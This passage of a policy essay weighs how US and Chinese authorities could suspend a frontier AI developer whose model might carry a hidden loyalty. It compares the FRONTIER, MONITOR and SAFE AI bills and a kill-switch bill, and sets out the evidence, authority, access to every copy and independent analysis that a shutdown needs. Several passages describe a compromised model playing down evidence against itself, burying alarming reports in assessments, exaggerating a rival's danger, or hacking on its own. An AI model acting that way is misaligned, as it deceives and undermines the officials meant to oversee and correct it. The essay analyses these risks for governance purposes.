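On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had agreed to this as a temporary step and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

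Three weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House was approving releases. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By early December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

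A developer can legally decline to give early access, but one deciding whether to volunteer it in late June had just seen a competitor lose two products for two weeks.

The June restriction is an encouraging precedent for how fast the state can act, but the conditions were easy. Anthropic cooperated, and the models were only days old, so few customers could have come to depend on them. A restriction on foreign nationals also gives American agencies no reason to stop using a model themselves. If officials suspected that a model had a hidden loyalty, they would first have to stop using it themselves.

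### Three bills and the showing each would require

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on what the government would have to show before blocking a model.

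The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed test for suspending a model. According to *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to that risk by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

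A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and his colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

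Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would reverse the burden by requiring developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials who were unsure could withhold approval. Hashim thinks this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three proposals with a formal Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the draft's emergency authority would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

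| Bill | Who could stop a model | On what showing | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, found in writing | For 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time |
| MONITOR Act | The federal licensing authority | None; the developer needs approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of commerce | An unacceptably dangerous model, or a serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | Emergency orders almost at once, most other powers after 18 months |

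The July FRONTIER test would fit a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but a model that quietly kept targets near one port off an officer's list would probably not meet it. No single omission would be likely to kill 50 people, and the definition excludes "lawful federal activity", which might cover anything a model does for the Pentagon. The MONITOR and SAFE tests are broader and could more easily cover a hidden loyalty, if somebody found it before release.

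The bill's coverage could also shrink. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the regulator raise that threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. As developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

The July bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An improvised order like the one in June, which may now fall in Jackson's twilight zone, would then fall in the category where he considered presidential power weakest. A president could still act on other legal grounds, such as export controls.

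Any of the bills would need competent people to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the July bill's definitions creates the under secretary who would do most of the work. That official would have 180 days to write the main rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a testing requirement run by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that because there are roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

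### The Chinese state's other holds

China's government can pressure an AI developer without a special statute. Its 2017 intelligence law requires every organization and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. State bodies can also take a small "golden share" in a company. In 2021 a state-backed firm acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Many large companies also have a Communist Party committee.

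Regulators can use these holds quickly. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech less than two weeks earlier. The company had no realistic prospect of winning a court ruling like *Youngstown*.

A state with this much leverage can easily stop a developer, but it may be no better than a state with less at discovering that it should. A 2024 technical standard for the security assessment requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank and requires acceptable answers to 90 percent of them. If a model showed a loyalty in only 1 situation out of 100,000, 1,000 tests would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. The standard also deals mostly with forbidden content. Someone who noticed that a model favored a powerful official might think it safer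 to keep quiet, whereas Anthropic could sue its government and publish much of the evidence.

Chinese developers have also released many of their best models as downloadable weights. The Chinese government can order a company to stop offering a model, but it cannot recall the copies people abroad have already made.

### What a successful shutdown needs

To stop a compromised developer, a state needs four things:

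1. evidence that something is wrong with the AI;
2. legal authority to act on it;
3. physical access to every copy that matters;
4. officials whose own analysis does not depend on the suspect AI.

All of them are harder to get when the developer's models already run inside the government.

Government use does produce some evidence, because agencies can keep the model's inputs and outputs. But the most revealing records will be classified, and the people with access to them will often be the ones who chose the model and rely on it. They also need enough evidence to persuade someone else. In the earlier example of a probe that tests models for hidden goals, about 32 percent of the alarms were correct. A secretary of commerce could hardly defend a 90-day shutdown with that. A second alarm would help a great deal if it came from an independent test of the same quality. Each alarm is 47 times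 as likely for a model with a hidden goal as for one without (94 percent against 2 percent), and the odds start at 1 to 99, so two alarms give odds of

(1/99) × 47 × 47 ≈ 22 to 1,

or a probability of about 96 percent. Two probes trained on the same examples would not be independent, and might both be fooled by the same honest model. The second test should therefore be of a different kind, such as an audit of the training data.

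An order restricting a developer may not stop a government from using the developer's model. The July FRONTIER bill would let the secretary of commerce restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. However, Claude Gov ran on computers that Anthropic did not control, so an order to Anthropic would not have switched it off. The Pentagon would have had to do that. It could do so without any new law, but it might not want to during a war, and only the president could settle a disagreement between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

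Investigators could also ask a judge for a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the computers hold evidence of a crime. Someone who secretly planted a loyalty in a model sold to the military has very likely committed a crime. If the AI acquired its goals by accident, there may be no crime, and the state would have to rely on regulation or the company's consent. The company is more likely to consent in that case, because its executives would have no plot to hide.

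Reaching every copy of a model is probably the hardest condition to meet in full. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, and a single server with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips has enough memory to run it. If there are copies at 20 sites and officials have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

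Officials may not need to shut down every server that could run a developer's AI. One server can run only a few copies at a useful speed, far fewer than the millions in Holden Karnofsky's argument, and large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. Closing those data centers would remove most of what the AI could do at the developer. But a single server on a classified network could still slant a decision, so officials should start with the government's own copies.

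*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Pentagon would probably refuse to let a developer control such a switch for the Pentagon's own copies, because Emil Michael's original complaint about Anthropic was that it might turn Claude off during an operation. For models inside the government, an agency rather than the supplier should hold the switch and practice using it.

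Officials can meet the other three conditions and still fail on independence. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would consult the director of national intelligence, who also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. But intelligence agencies use frontier models, and analysts would probably have used AI to prepare the assessment the director reads. If they used the suspect model, it could describe the evidence against itself as weak, or play it down without lying by placing the most alarming report deep in the assessment.

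Auditors have the same problem. In both *AuditBench* and Lamerton and Roger's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did some of the auditing. That is harmless in research on other companies' models, but a government that used Claude to investigate Anthropic would need a second method that did not depend on Claude. Another developer's model would be better, though it might have been trained on some of the same data or on Claude's output.

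The safest arrangement is a small team that can work from raw records without any frontier model, even if slowly. The team has to exist before a crisis, because an agency that has replaced most of its analysts with AI cannot assemble one in a week.

### Protection or abuse

Supporters of stronger powers argue that companies cannot be the only ones able to stop their own AI. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, Lieu argued that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. He cited a hack that OpenAI's models had carried out on their own and the White House's June restrictions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing about the Anthropic dispute, made a similar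 argument on the military's side, objecting to a private company having a veto over lawful operations.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress because the bill would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was.

The case against strong powers rests on how the government has used the ones it has. Judge Lin found that officials had used a supply chain designation to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. If the same officials could have closed the company for 45 days on a preliminary determination, they might well have done so in February. Kevin Frazier, who criticized the D.C. Circuit for upholding the other designation, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the executive order "AI Governance by Phone Call", as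 Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The phrase fits what happened in June, when officials decided who could use two companies' models but published no evidence or standard that the companies could contest. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that criticism was mounting by the end of the month.

David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, told reporters that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". A government that hears this from a developer almost has to act, and it may have to do so before it can explain why in public.

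Both sides have a good point, and a compromised AI strengthens both arguments. It makes acting too late more harmful, but it also has an incentive to gain influence over the state's power to close companies. For example, analysts might use one developer's compromised model to assess a rival's model, and it might exaggerate the danger. The government could then suspend the rival under a safety law and move the rival's work to the compromised developer. This would give the AI more influence over the state and remove the competitor most likely to expose the fault.

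The procedures that protect companies from vindictive officials would also make it harder to use these powers against a rival developer. A written finding gives the rival's engineers claims to check, a hearing lets them present their own tests, and an expiry date means someone has to review the evidence again. The July FRONTIER bill's main strength is that it includes all three, although its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high to cover most hidden loyalties.

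Congress could get more of both kinds of protection by requiring stronger evidence for more drastic actions. An agency should be able to stop using a model on a modest suspicion, since the developer would lose only one customer for a while. Access to training records could require somewhat stronger evidence. Closing the company's data centers should require strong evidence and a quick review by a judge. These rules would not restrain a president who had planted the loyalty, because all three bills give the power to stop a model to officials who answer to the president. In that case, only Congress or the courts could act, and they would need their own analysts.
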